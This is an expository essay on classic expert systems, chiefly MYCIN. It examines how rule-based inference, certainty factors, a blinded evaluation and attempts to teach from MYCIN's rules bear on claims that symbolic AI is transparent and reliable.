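# Expert systems and the assumption that symbolic AI is transparent and reliable

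## Expert systems and the case for readable rules

An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying stored knowledge, usually if-then rules that its builders took from human experts. Ross King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, puts DENDRAL first, which a Stanford team developed in the 1960s and 1970s to infer the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings. MYCIN, also from Stanford, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections, and XCON worked out which parts a computer order required. The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, an exhibit text from 1985–86, put the number of expert systems in industrial use at several hundred. Visitors to the exhibit could bargain with one over a box of strawberries.

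Expert systems belong to symbolic AI, the branch of the field in which people write knowledge down as explicit statements for a program to manipulate. Most AI of the 2020s is instead trained by adjusting a very large set of numbers, which nobody can read like a sentence. The rules of an expert system were close to plain English, and a doctor could read a medical rule and object to it. Many people therefore expected such programs to be easy to understand and correct, and for that reason trustworthy, and some still do. This expectation combines several different assumptions, and separating them requires some knowledge of how the programs work.

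### Rules, facts and an inference engine

In *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, which first appeared in 1977, Davis and King divide a rule-based program into three parts: a set of rules, what they call the data base, which holds the facts of the current case, and an interpreter, or inference engine, which decides which rules to apply and in what order. The rules and any standing facts about the subject make up the knowledge base.

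Suppose a plant nursery wants a program to advise customers about ailing houseplants, and begins with three rules:

1. If the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, then the plant is overwatered.
2. If the plant is overwatered and the pot has no drainage hole, then the roots are rotting.
3. If the roots are rotting, then repot the plant in dry soil.

A customer types in everything she can see: yellow leaves, wet soil and no hole in the pot. The engine compares these facts with the "if" part of each rule. Only Rule 1 matches, so it "fires", meaning that the engine applies it and adds a new fact to the data base, that the plant is overwatered. On the next pass Rule 2 also matches, and the engine adds its conclusion about the roots. Rule 3 then matches, and the advice to repot appears on the screen. In this method, called forward chaining, the engine starts from the data and works towards whatever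 follows.

Backward chaining starts from a goal, such as deciding whether the customer should repot her plant. The engine searches for a rule whose "then" part bears on that goal and finds Rule 3. Rule 3 depends on whether the roots are rotting, so that becomes the new goal and leads to Rule 2, which leads in the same way to Rule 1. No rule has a conclusion about the colour of leaves, so the program asks the customer. If she answers that they are green, Rule 1 fails and so does the rest of the chain, and she never has to inspect the soil or turn the pot over. DENDRAL used forward chaining and MYCIN used backward chaining.

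With these three rules, at most one new rule can fire at a time. In a larger set, several may match at once, and the engine then needs a way to choose among them, called conflict resolution. Davis and King list several methods in use: choosing the rule that ranks highest in a fixed order, the most specific rule, or the rule that matches the most recently updated fact. MYCIN's engine avoided most of this choice by running every rule relevant to the current goal.

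### The argument for rules

None of the nursery's rules mentions another rule. Rule 2 fires after Rule 1 only because Rule 1 adds a fact that Rule 2 matches. Davis and King considered this perhaps the most fundamental characteristic of the method, and most of the case for readable rules is based on it.

In a conventional program of the period, one procedure called another by name, at a point the programmer had chosen. Anyone who added a procedure had to edit other parts of the program to call it, and removing one would generally cripple the rest. A rule, however, includes the conditions under which it is relevant. The nursery can add a rule about plants that stand in dark corners without changing the three it already has. Davis and King call a program highly modular if a person can change, add or delete any unit "with no unanticipated change to other functional units", and they suggest demonstrating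 this by repeatedly removing rules. They report that many rule-based systems go on behaving reasonably for some time, since any rule that still fires has had its conditions met. Adding knowledge is easiest with backward chaining, where the builder can "throw the rule in the pot" because the order of the rules usually does not matter.

Explaining the program's reasoning was meant to take little extra work. If each rule is a self-contained piece of knowledge, then accounting for one step should be, in Davis and King's words, "as simple as stating the corresponding rule". A customer who wonders why the nursery's program asks about a drainage hole can call up Rule 2. The fixed format of rules makes this practical, because one part of the program can execute a rule while another part takes it apart and prints it in English. The explanation therefore comes from the same rule the program executes,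 whereas a separate manual may be out of date. Davis and King add that this works only to the extent that each rule contains all the context a reader needs.

The case for readable rules also rested on the practical problem of getting expertise into a program. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, looked back on more than a decade of work at Stanford, including DENDRAL and MYCIN, and concluded that a knowledge base is built by repeated refinement, not by transferring facts in bulk. The specialist has to see what the program does, find the faulty piece of knowledge and correct it, which is possible only if the program's vocabulary is natural to a specialist. Buchanan made transparency one of three marks of an expert system, along with usefulness and high performance. He granted that statistical pattern-recognition programs performed well on many important problems, but complained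 that going back over the algebra of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gave a person in the field little insight.

The argument's proponents acknowledged its limits from the start. Davis and King thought rules suited subjects made up of many loosely connected situations, such as clinical medicine, but were awkward where a few laws cover everything, as in much of physics, or where the task is a complex sequence of dependent steps.

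Forty years later, researchers still link explicit rules with trust. *Lighthouse* (2026), a paper on a digital assistant for civil rights archives, credits rule-based chatbots with predictable behaviour and traceability to authoritative sources, and calls them "well-suited for safety-critical domains such as healthcare". In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) describe ways of joining a language model to a rule engine and assign to the rules "whatever must be guaranteed, audited or explained". However, their guide for designers includes cases in which the language model alone did as well as the combination, or better.

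### Four claims in one phrase

To call a program of this kind "transparent and reliable" is to make at least four claims about it:

- A competent person can read and understand each rule.
- A user can trace each conclusion back to the rules and facts that produced it.
- A person who studies the program can predict how the whole of it will behave.
- The results are right in the conditions where people actually use it.

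Official frameworks already separate reliability from transparency. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI from NIST, the US standards agency, which has one entry for validity and reliability and another for accountability and transparency. The nursery's program shows why even that division is too coarse.

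The program's three rules are readable, in that anyone who keeps houseplants can understand the text of each. Its conclusions are also traceable. After a consultation, the program can print that it advised repotting because of Rule 3, which fired because of Rule 2, and so on back to the yellow leaves. Such a trace explains one decision after it has been made, which helps someone who has to check or contest it. Much of what Handschuh and colleagues mean by auditing seems to be of this kind.

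Predicting a system's advice takes more than understanding each rule. Suppose the nursery adds a fourth rule: if the leaves are yellow and the plant has had no fertiliser for a year, then feed it. This advice is sound enough on its own. Suppose also that a forward-chaining engine fires the first matching rule on its list, skips rules that have already fired, and stops as soon as it has advice to give. A customer brings in a plant that meets every condition in all four rules. If the new rule is at the bottom of the list, the engine fires Rules 1, 2 and 3 and advises repotting. Moving the new rule to the top makes it fire first, so the engine advises the customer to fertilise a plant with rotting roots. The text of the four rules is the same in both versions. The advice differs because of rule interaction, the effect of one rule on whether, when or with what result another applies, which no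 single rule contains.

Real programs also behaved like this. Davis and King describe simulations by the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell of a human memory experiment. Some versions differed only in that two rules had been swapped, yet they behaved very differently. Davis and King also describe five rules for adding two single digits, which a conventional program does with a short and obvious loop. If the fifth rule is moved ahead of the first, the program does not add at all. They write that the overall behaviour of such a system "may not be at all evident from a simple review of its rules".

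They trace this to the same feature that makes rules modular. Rules communicate only by leaving facts in a common store, and any rule may respond to any fact, so a reader following the program has to keep the entire store in mind and go through every rule at each step. Reading the rules shows what knowledge the program contains far better than it shows how the program will run. Although their paper is largely favourable to the method, Davis and King judged rule-based programs to be "in general, less transparent than equivalent procedural routines" where overall behaviour matters.

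The difficulty is worse with some engines than with others, and the Stanford researchers did not quite agree on which. Buchanan wanted a control structure simple enough for the expert to foresee the effect of new knowledge, and for that purpose he preferred DENDRAL's forward chaining to MYCIN's backward chaining. Davis and King found backward chaining the easiest to follow, because it resembles part of the way people reason. Neither paper reports a test in which experts tried to predict a program's output. It is therefore useful to call rules and programs "readable" if a person can understand their text piece by piece, and to reserve "transparent" for the stronger property that a person can explain and predict the behaviour of the whole.

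Readable rules can still give bad advice. Suppose a customer owns a papyrus, a marsh plant that likes to stand in water. Its pot therefore has no drainage hole, and a few of the oldest leaves have yellowed with age. All the conditions hold, so Rules 1, 2 and 3 fire in order and the program advises moving the plant into dry soil, which is wrong for a marsh plant. The trace is complete, and anyone who had studied the rules could have predicted the advice. However, the program prints it in the same form as it would for an overwatered cactus, with no sign that this case is different.

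Brittleness is sudden, unannounced failure when a case falls outside what the rule writers anticipated. The term goes back at least to McCarthy (1984), one of the founders of AI, who called expert systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not detect their own limitations. He attributed this to a lack of common sense. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, took up his description and applied the term to large software in general when it meets problems that its builders did not foresee. Buchanan had already listed "little knowledge of own scope and limitations" among the characteristics of the state of the art in 1981.

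A program is reliable if it gives acceptable results across the conditions it will actually meet. That depends on the plants and the customers as much as on the rules. In *The Organization of Expert Systems*, Stefik, Aikins and colleagues (1982) described what the simplest kind of rule-based program assumes. The data must have no errors or gaps, and applying the knowledge systematically must never lead to a false or even a tentative conclusion. The order in which rules fire then makes no difference. They remarked that people who have not looked closely tend to believe most problems meet these conditions, and that most real tasks do not. Ross King makes a similar reservation in a passage that otherwise praises expert systems. He writes that they did not hallucinate "provided that the encoded facts and inference rules were correct" and the engine was sound.

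Turning what experts know into correct rules was slow and difficult, a problem known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Experts often could not put into words the knowledge behind their own judgements, as King notes, and what they could articulate took long collaboration to formalise. Buchanan reports an estimate by Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, that the knowledge base of his system AL/X grew by about two rules a week, allowing for the time spent finding and correcting errors. At that pace, 500 rules would take nearly five years. Buchanan concluded that an expert system could cover only a small part of its subject. Unforeseen cases were therefore likely to come up, and each required more rules, written at the same slow rate.

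## MYCIN: good test results and failures at the edge of its domain

MYCIN shows how well an expert system could perform in a narrow subject. It advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and later on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to treat these illnesses before a laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN had to work from incomplete evidence. It determined whether the patient needed drugs, which organisms the drugs should cover, and which drugs would cover them and were not ruled out by an allergy or something else.

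Buchanan built MYCIN with Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford. DENDRAL had kept much of its chemistry in ordinary program code. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their book on the project, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) recall that they wanted MYCIN to use only rules, to see whether that was possible in a field as complex as medicine. MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and about 500 a few years later. It had a fixed list of 120 organisms. Rules linked evidence directly to 25 of them, and the program reached the others through tables or the results of earlier cultures.

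One of the meningitis rules appears, in slightly simplified English, in Clancey (1982), *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a study by a member of the project. It is Rule 543, and its content is as follows:

- If the infection needing treatment is meningitis, and
- there is only circumstantial evidence in this case, and
- the infection is bacterial, and
- the patient is on corticosteroids (drugs that weaken the immune system),
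- then the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

The engine chained backwards from the goal of recommending a therapy, and it might ask whether the patient was a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences). The doctor could then type WHY, and the program replied that the answer would help it decide whether the patient was immunosuppressed. A second WHY produced the next step, whether the patient had received corticosteroids, and a third produced Rule 543 with its three organisms. A doctor could read the rules and trace a conclusion through them, as the builders had intended. This did not show whether the conclusion was good medicine, which the builders tested in a different way.

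### The blinded test

The results of an earlier evaluation, on blood infections, were encouraging but hard to interpret, because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a later test in which the judges did not know which advice came from the program. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten meningitis patients from a county hospital's records. The cases were deliberately difficult and varied, with at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis.

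Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each read a written summary of every case and prescribed a treatment. MYCIN worked from the same summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if a judge considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

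| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most judges approved (of 10) | Cases in which a treatable organism was missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (range) | 34–50 | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, 65%, and the specialists averaged 55.5%. Scores were low because the judges often disagreed. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it prescribed penicillin. Four judges had chosen the same drug, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. MYCIN also prescribed drugs sparingly. Neither MYCIN nor the doctors who had treated the patients missed a treatable organism, but in six of the ten cases the doctors gave two or three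 drugs where one or none would have been enough.

The test was fair, and better than most programs of the period received. Yu had written the meningitis rules, so the blinding mattered. However, the statistically significant difference that Yu and colleagues found was among the ten prescribers as a group, which included a student who scored 30%. MYCIN led the best faculty specialist by two ratings out of 80, and all 80 came from the same ten patients. The treating doctors matched MYCIN on the number of cases in which most judges approved.

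MYCIN's record of missing no treatable organisms in ten cases is also limited evidence, because a program that missed one in a quarter of cases would still get through ten without a miss about 6% of the time. The researchers called the small number of cases their main limitation and explained that each judge already had 100 prescriptions to rate. They also said that several hundred other cases, from records, current patients and the literature, had confirmed the program's competence.

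The researchers concluded that the data demonstrated MYCIN's reliability, but the data support only a claim about difficult meningitis cases that someone has already written up. To show that MYCIN was reliable more generally, the test would also have needed patients whose illness was not meningitis and doctors entering facts during a working day. The readability of the rules did not affect the result. The judges saw only the prescriptions, so the same test would have worked on a program that nobody could read.

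### Why it stayed off the wards

Yu and colleagues called for further studies in clinics and left open whether doctors would accept the program, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible. The builders had meant to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. They retired its knowledge base in 1978, the year before the evaluation appeared in a medical journal.

Buchanan and Shortliffe attribute the decision to what they had learned about putting such a program into clinical use, not to doubts about the quality of its advice. In another chapter of their book, *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, they recall expecting that the program would be more acceptable because it could explain its reasoning. They had also given it help commands and automatic spelling correction. Even so, using it meant answering a long series of typed questions. In one consultation that Clancey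 reproduces, question 39 was whether the patient had burns.

Explanations may have made MYCIN more acceptable, but they did not make it quick to use. ONCOCIN, a later Stanford program for cancer treatment, had a screen that imitated the paper form already used on the ward. *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) says this design helped considerably to win doctors over.

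### Certainty factors

The numbers in Rule 543 are certainty factors. The specialists who supplied the rules kept saying that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it, so the builders gave each such conclusion a number from -1 to 1 for how strongly the evidence supported it or counted against it. If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, the engine combines them as

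x + y(1 - x).

The first rule leaves a gap of 1 - x between the evidence so far and certainty, and the second rule closes a fraction y of that gap. The total rises with each new piece of support, never passes 1, and is the same whichever rule fires first.

Rule 535 also deals with bacterial meningitis for which there is only circumstantial evidence. If the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic, it gives 0.3 to *Diplococcus pneumoniae* and 0.2 to *E. coli*. For an alcoholic patient on corticosteroids, both rules fire, and the support for *E. coli* becomes 0.4 + 0.2 × (1 - 0.4) = 0.52.

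Neither rule states the medical reasoning needed to judge whether 0.52 is right, but Clancey worked it out. Steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by organisms that normally live in the body, such as *E. coli*. Alcoholism also makes the patient a compromised host, and it can let organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs. The two rules therefore rest partly on the same fact about the patient, but the formula adds their support together as if they were independent.

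David Heckerman, a computer scientist and pathologist, later worked out what the formula assumes. In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, he translates each certainty factor into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among patients with the disease than among those without it. A positive factor c corresponds to a ratio of 1/(1 - c). For *E. coli*, the steroid rule's 0.4 becomes a ratio of 1.67 and the alcoholism rule's 0.2 becomes 1.25. Multiplying them gives 2.08, which translates back to 0.52, the same result as MYCIN's formula. The formula is thus equivalent to Bayes' theorem if the two pieces of evidence are independent both among patients with the disease and among those without it. In this example, alcoholism would have to be equally common among *E. coli* meningitis patients who take steroids and those who do not, and likewise among patients whose meningitis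 has another cause.

The shared mechanism makes this doubtful. If steroids had already weakened a patient's defences as much as alcoholism could, the drinking would add nothing and the answer should stay at 0.4. If the two together did far more damage than either alone, 0.52 would be too low. Determining which is true would require data on patients with both conditions. A specialist could read Rule 543 and Rule 535, agree with each, and have no reason to suspect a problem with the combined result.

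Heckerman traced the trouble to the modularity that had made rules attractive. A logical rule holds no matter how its conditions became known or what else is true, but an uncertain rule generally does not. Suppose a program includes the rule that a sounding burglar alarm probably means a burglary. A radio report of an earthquake makes it more likely that the alarm went off, so the program rates a burglary as more likely. It should rate a burglary as less likely, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against burglary does not solve the problem, since that rule would also apply when nobody had reported an alarm. To get every case right, the program would need a separate rule for each combination of observations.

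Heckerman also argued that the independence certainty factors require is "essentially impossible to satisfy" when there are more than two competing explanations, and MYCIN had 120 organisms to choose from. Its builders had introduced certainty factors partly to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the simple Bayesian programs of the day, but by his analysis certainty factors relied on stronger assumptions.

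### The builders' reply

Barclay Adams, of Massachusetts General Hospital, analysed the assumptions of MYCIN's certainty-factor model in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976). Shortliffe had written an internal memo before the paper appeared, raising several of the same objections and describing five alternative models. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, the project adopted none of these models, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN's decisions were already so good.

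MYCIN's developers did change the formula for combining conflicting evidence. In the original version, eight or nine rules might together give a conclusion a support of 0.999, and a single opposing rule of strength 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199. MYCIN ignored any conclusion whose support did not exceed 0.2, so one contrary finding could cancel all the others. According to the chapter, this occasionally led the program to incorrect inferences. A revised formula, used from about 1977, gave 0.99 for the same evidence. The fault was in how the program combined rules, so rewording any one rule would not have fixed it.

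The strongest evidence for the builders' view is an experiment that Clancey and Greg Cooper ran in 1979 on the ten cases from the blinded test. They rounded every certainty factor in the rules to a coarser scale and ran the cases again. When they rounded the factors to multiples of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases, but the recommended treatment changed in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in only three.

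The chapter gives sensible reasons for this. MYCIN's chains of rules were short, most conclusions came from a single rule, and one antibiotic often covers many organisms. MYCIN also had to produce a group of likely causes rather than a single best diagnosis. Buchanan and Shortliffe agreed with Adams that a program that had to name a single cause might have done worse.

So for these patients the precise numbers mattered little. But rounding the numbers does not test the independence assumption, because every run combined them with the same formula. The experiment also used only ten cases, all meningitis. Much of the stability came from the use of broad-spectrum drugs, so other programs using certainty factors would not necessarily be as stable.

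Some of the people who wrote MYCIN's rules thought the certainty factors mattered. In an exchange of messages in 1976, Yu denied that the meningitis rules were insensitive to them. He was using values as small as 0.05 and 0.1 because he thought several weak clues should add up. Two rules at 0.1 combine to 0.19, which MYCIN treated as nothing, but a third brings the total to 0.27, which counts, so the effect of each rule depends on which others have fired. Clancey objected that nobody could weigh such a weak clue independently of its context, and that adjusting these small numbers to improve the program's performance would undermine the idea of a rule as a self-contained piece of knowledge. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging Yu's system.

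It was unclear what a certainty factor measured. Some came from published statistics on disease. Most mixed probability with the consequences of being wrong, and some also reflected the author's doubts about the rule. The rule for burned patients, for example, gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. A doctor who read the number could not tell how much of it reflected the organism's likelihood and how much reflected the danger of missing it.

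Shortliffe himself later joined the critics of the certainty-factor model. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, recommends replacing the model with belief networks, diagrams that show which facts depend on which and follow the ordinary laws of probability.

### Cholera and the wind from the Valley

The disputes over certainty factors concerned the kinds of patients MYCIN's rules were written for. In 1984, McCarthy argued that expert systems were brittle and gave an example of a patient outside that group. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, he wrote, the program would recommend two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of cholera long before then.

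Cholera kills through massive fluid loss, and the urgent treatment is to replace the fluid. MYCIN's rules dealt with organisms and the drugs that act on them. To foresee the bad advice from the rules alone, a reader would have had to know about cholera already and notice that something was missing. McCarthy assumed that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. That is a reasonable defence of MYCIN as an adviser to doctors, but it means that the doctor had to know the limits of the program's advice. Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN would be most valuable to physicians with limited experience of a particular infection, who would be the least likely to notice such an omission.

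Clancey's example involves meningitis itself, which can be caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus that lives in the soil of California's San Joaquin Valley. Doctors associated this form of the disease with people who had been to the Valley. Then unusual winds carried the fungus to the San Francisco Bay Area, and people who had not been to the Valley became ill. Clancey remarked that such a case "violates all the rules" and counted it among the problems that MYCIN could not diagnose. A human expert could make sense of it, because the disease still worked in the usual way and only the fungus's route to the patient had changed.

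He offers this as an argument and does not report running MYCIN on any of these patients. Still, a review of the rules seems unlikely to have helped, because the exception came to light when people fell ill. In an ordinary year, a specialist asked whether *Coccidioides* infection points to a stay in the Valley would have correctly said yes.

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik use MYCIN to illustrate a general problem. In systems of this type, they write, the explicit representations "often do not specify the limitations of that knowledge". MYCIN linked symptoms to diseases and diseases to treatments, but it had no model of how a disease produces symptoms or how a treatment cures it, so it had nothing to fall back on when a link failed. Clancey similarly argues that doctors can decide when to break a rule because they know the reason for it. Buchanan and Shortliffe concluded that their method suits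 problems that designers can treat as a "closed world", with a limited vocabulary that covers everything relevant, whereas the Bay Area cases depended on the weather.

Builders can program some of an expert system's limits into it. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik advise them to work out with the expert where the knowledge stops applying. A check that excluded every patient without a blood infection or meningitis would have caught McCarthy's cholera patient, but not the Bay Area patients, who did have meningitis.

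## What MYCIN's rules left out: the attempt to teach from them

Clancey's view of when doctors can break rules came from trying to teach medical students with MYCIN's knowledge base. The job seemed modest because MYCIN had performed about as well as specialists, its rules could be displayed in English, and it could already answer questions about its own reasoning. If readable rules make a program easy to understand, students who worked through MYCIN's rules should have learned how to diagnose an infection.

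### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

The explanation facility began as a tool for finding bugs. Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed as LISP code the rule MYCIN was working on. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, the group realised at its weekly meetings that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW. The group later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a program of this kind.

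In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how MYCIN generated explanations. Rule writers built rules from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template whose blanks the program filled in. During a consultation, MYCIN kept a "history tree" that recorded each goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and why any of them had failed. The WHY command moved up this tree, while HOW moved down it.

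In one consultation, question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category, followed by Rule 037 in two parts. The first part lists what MYCIN has already established: the organism is a rod, it is gram-negative (a reaction to a laboratory stain), and it can grow with or without oxygen. The second part contains the condition still to be checked. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up to the goal of identifying the organism. When the doctor uses HOW to ask how the point about oxygen was established, MYCIN cites Rule 027. For the stain, it prints "You said so" and the question number.

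These answers accurately recorded what the program did. But as Clancey explains, MYCIN always treated WHY as a request for the rule that needed the fact and what that rule would conclude. A doctor who wanted to know why it matters where a patient caught an infection got the same reply. Davis had already pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer in any other sense. Scott and colleagues wrote that printing a rule could be enough of an explanation if its contents adequately showed why the program had acted.

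### GUIDON and the tetracycline rule

GUIDON, the tutoring program that Clancey built on MYCIN, depended on that condition. A student discussed a patient with a suspected infection, and GUIDON took its medical content from MYCIN's rules. According to *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, another chapter of the book, GUIDON kept its teaching methods separate from the medicine so that the methods could be tried in other subjects. Clancey and his colleagues thought they were simply putting MYCIN's explanation facility to a new use. Clancey found it "completely surprising" how little the facility could do for a student.

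Clancey argued that many, if not most, of the problems of teaching also come up in explaining advice to any inexperienced user. This was his answer to the fair objection that MYCIN's explanations were for doctors, who would already know most of the rules and need only a reminder. Yu and colleagues also had inexperienced users in mind.

Clancey had run into the difficulty years before, soon after he joined the project in January 1975. That April he wrote an essay about why one short rule was so hard to understand. The rule was not to prescribe tetracycline if the patient is under eight years old. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

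The rule against giving children tetracycline exists because the drug settles in their developing bones and can permanently blacken their teeth. A doctor who knows this also knows when to ignore the rule. An untreated infection might kill the child, so in a bad enough case the doctor may have to prescribe the drug despite the risk to the teeth. Someone who has only the text of the rule cannot make that judgement, because the rule would have the same form if the drug stopped children's hearts.

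Clancey found that physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or gave a reason so slowly and tentatively that they could hardly have been using it. The steps between a child's age and the decision about the drug are the same for every patient, so nobody needs to go through them each time, and the specialists were not careless to leave them out.

Adding the reason to the rule raises the question of how much to add. Clancey expanded the tetracycline rule into a chain that ran from the drug's deposition in bone to discoloured teeth, then to an undesirable change in the body, and finally to the decision not to prescribe it. Each link could be expanded again, and the explanation would soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. In practice people stop at a claim they already accept, and most accept that black teeth are undesirable.

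However, an explanation can be satisfying and still be wrong. Medical students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Clancey notes that biologists had discredited this account, though it was still a useful memory aid. A doctor who judges a program by whether its reasons seem right could approve a sound rule on false grounds, and presumably an unsound rule too.

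Many rules need no such explanation. One MYCIN rule was that a male patient is not pregnant, and others followed from a definition or from the properties that identify an organism. Clancey thought it was enough to state what kind of rule each of these was. The problem was with causal rules, which connect something in a patient's history to a disease, or a drug to its effects.

### Rule 535 taken apart

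Rule 535, the alcoholism rule whose certainty factors combined with those of the steroid rule, reads as follows in lightly simplified English:

- If the infection needing treatment is meningitis, and
- there is only circumstantial evidence in this case, and
- the meningitis is bacterial, and
- the patient is over 17, and
- the patient is an alcoholic,
- then the cause may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

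Clancey found that only the last of the rule's five conditions expresses its medical point, which is that alcoholism makes these organisms more likely. But a reader would naturally take all five as medical conditions of equal standing.

He calls the age condition a screening clause. MYCIN tests conditions in order and gives up on a rule when one fails, so a child's age prevents the program from asking whether the child is an alcoholic. The rule's author had assumed that children do not drink heavily, which is a fact about society, but the written rule reads like a claim that alcoholism affects a 16-year-old's meninges differently.

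The first three conditions set the order of work. To test whether the infection is meningitis, MYCIN tries every rule that bears on what infection the patient has, not just the rules about meningitis, before it moves to the next condition. About 40 rules have the same three opening conditions, and together with a few others they make MYCIN work from the general to the particular: whether there is an infection, which infection it is, whether it is bacterial, and which bacteria the drugs should cover.

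This is a sensible plan, and Clancey thought students could learn from it, but no rule states it. He recovered it by drawing MYCIN's goals as a tree and listing the order in which the engine finished them. MYCIN could not explain why it considered meningitis before bacteria, because only the order of two conditions joined by "and" reflected that decision. That order makes no difference in ordinary logic, so a reader has no reason to notice it.

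The rule at the top of the tree is even less like a statement of medical fact, because it is a procedure written in the form of a rule. Its conditions make MYCIN gather information about the patient's cultures, decide whether the organisms in them need treatment, and consider whether to cover other organisms as well. Its conclusion is to work out the best therapy.

Clancey later wrote a program that removed the screening and context conditions from rules. This left a single condition in the vast majority of MYCIN's rules. The removed conditions were there to avoid asking some questions or to direct the engine, but their wording did not distinguish them from the medical content.

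### An order that meant nothing

The order of conditions within a rule often reflected a decision by its author, but the order of the rules did not. When several rules concerned the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order. In a consultation that Clancey reproduces, the program asks about neurosurgery because of Rule 511, then about crowded living conditions because of Rule 533, then about alcoholism because of Rule 535. It asks about burns five questions later because that rule is number 578. A physician would usually choose a question to test a suspicion.

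MYCIN tried all the relevant rules anyway, so this order seldom affected its advice, but it mattered a great deal to someone trying to learn from the program. The order of the questions came partly from a sound diagnostic plan and partly from the numbering, and a student could not tell which was which. Typing WHY did not help, because MYCIN printed a rule in either case.

The meaning of a few rules did depend on when the engine applied them. For example, if it is not known whether an organism needs oxygen, and the laboratory took the culture more than two days ago, one rule gives 0.5 to each of two kinds of organism that can be slow to appear. The engine holds back any rule that refers to its own conclusion, so "not known" here means still unknown after the engine has tried every ordinary rule on the subject. The rule is a fallback, but a reader has to know how the engine works to recognise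 it as one.

Clancey's most daunting example is a rule about protein in the spinal fluid. It divides the possible readings into five ranges and assigns 18 certainty factors to bacterial, viral, fungal and tubercular meningitis. The expert explained to him in one sentence that he thinks of a virus below 40 and of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis above 100. That explanation rested on the more general idea that infection stimulates protein production and a high reading suggests a severe or long-lasting illness. Anyone can read the 18 numbers, but a physician new to MYCIN would have to find out why they were there before changing one.

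### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey divided the missing knowledge into support, structure and strategy. Support knowledge is the reason a rule holds, which for Rule 543 is the effect of steroids on the immune system. Structural knowledge is how the concepts of a subject fit together. For example, steroids are one of several things that can weaken a patient's defences, and the three organisms in Rule 543 belong to a group of unusual causes of meningitis. Strategic knowledge is the plan for using this knowledge, such as considering the common causes of a disease first and then looking for anything about the patient that would make the unusual ones worth considering.

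MYCIN's knowledge base did not record even that *E. coli* is a bacterium. One rule went directly from a very low white blood cell count to *E. coli* and two other organisms. A doctor would recognise the low count as a sign of weakened immunity, which also underlay the steroid rule, but the two rules shared no term for it. Rules that drew on the same weakness in a patient could therefore look unrelated, which made it harder to notice when MYCIN's formula counted that weakness twice.

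To show what a better explanation might contain, Clancey's program matched the 40 rules for bacterial meningitis to the stages of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For Rule 535, it printed the two effects of alcoholism that Clancey had identified, one on the lungs and one on the patient's defences. This is much closer to what a student needs, but the student still has to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat and that it reaches the brain's membranes through the blood.

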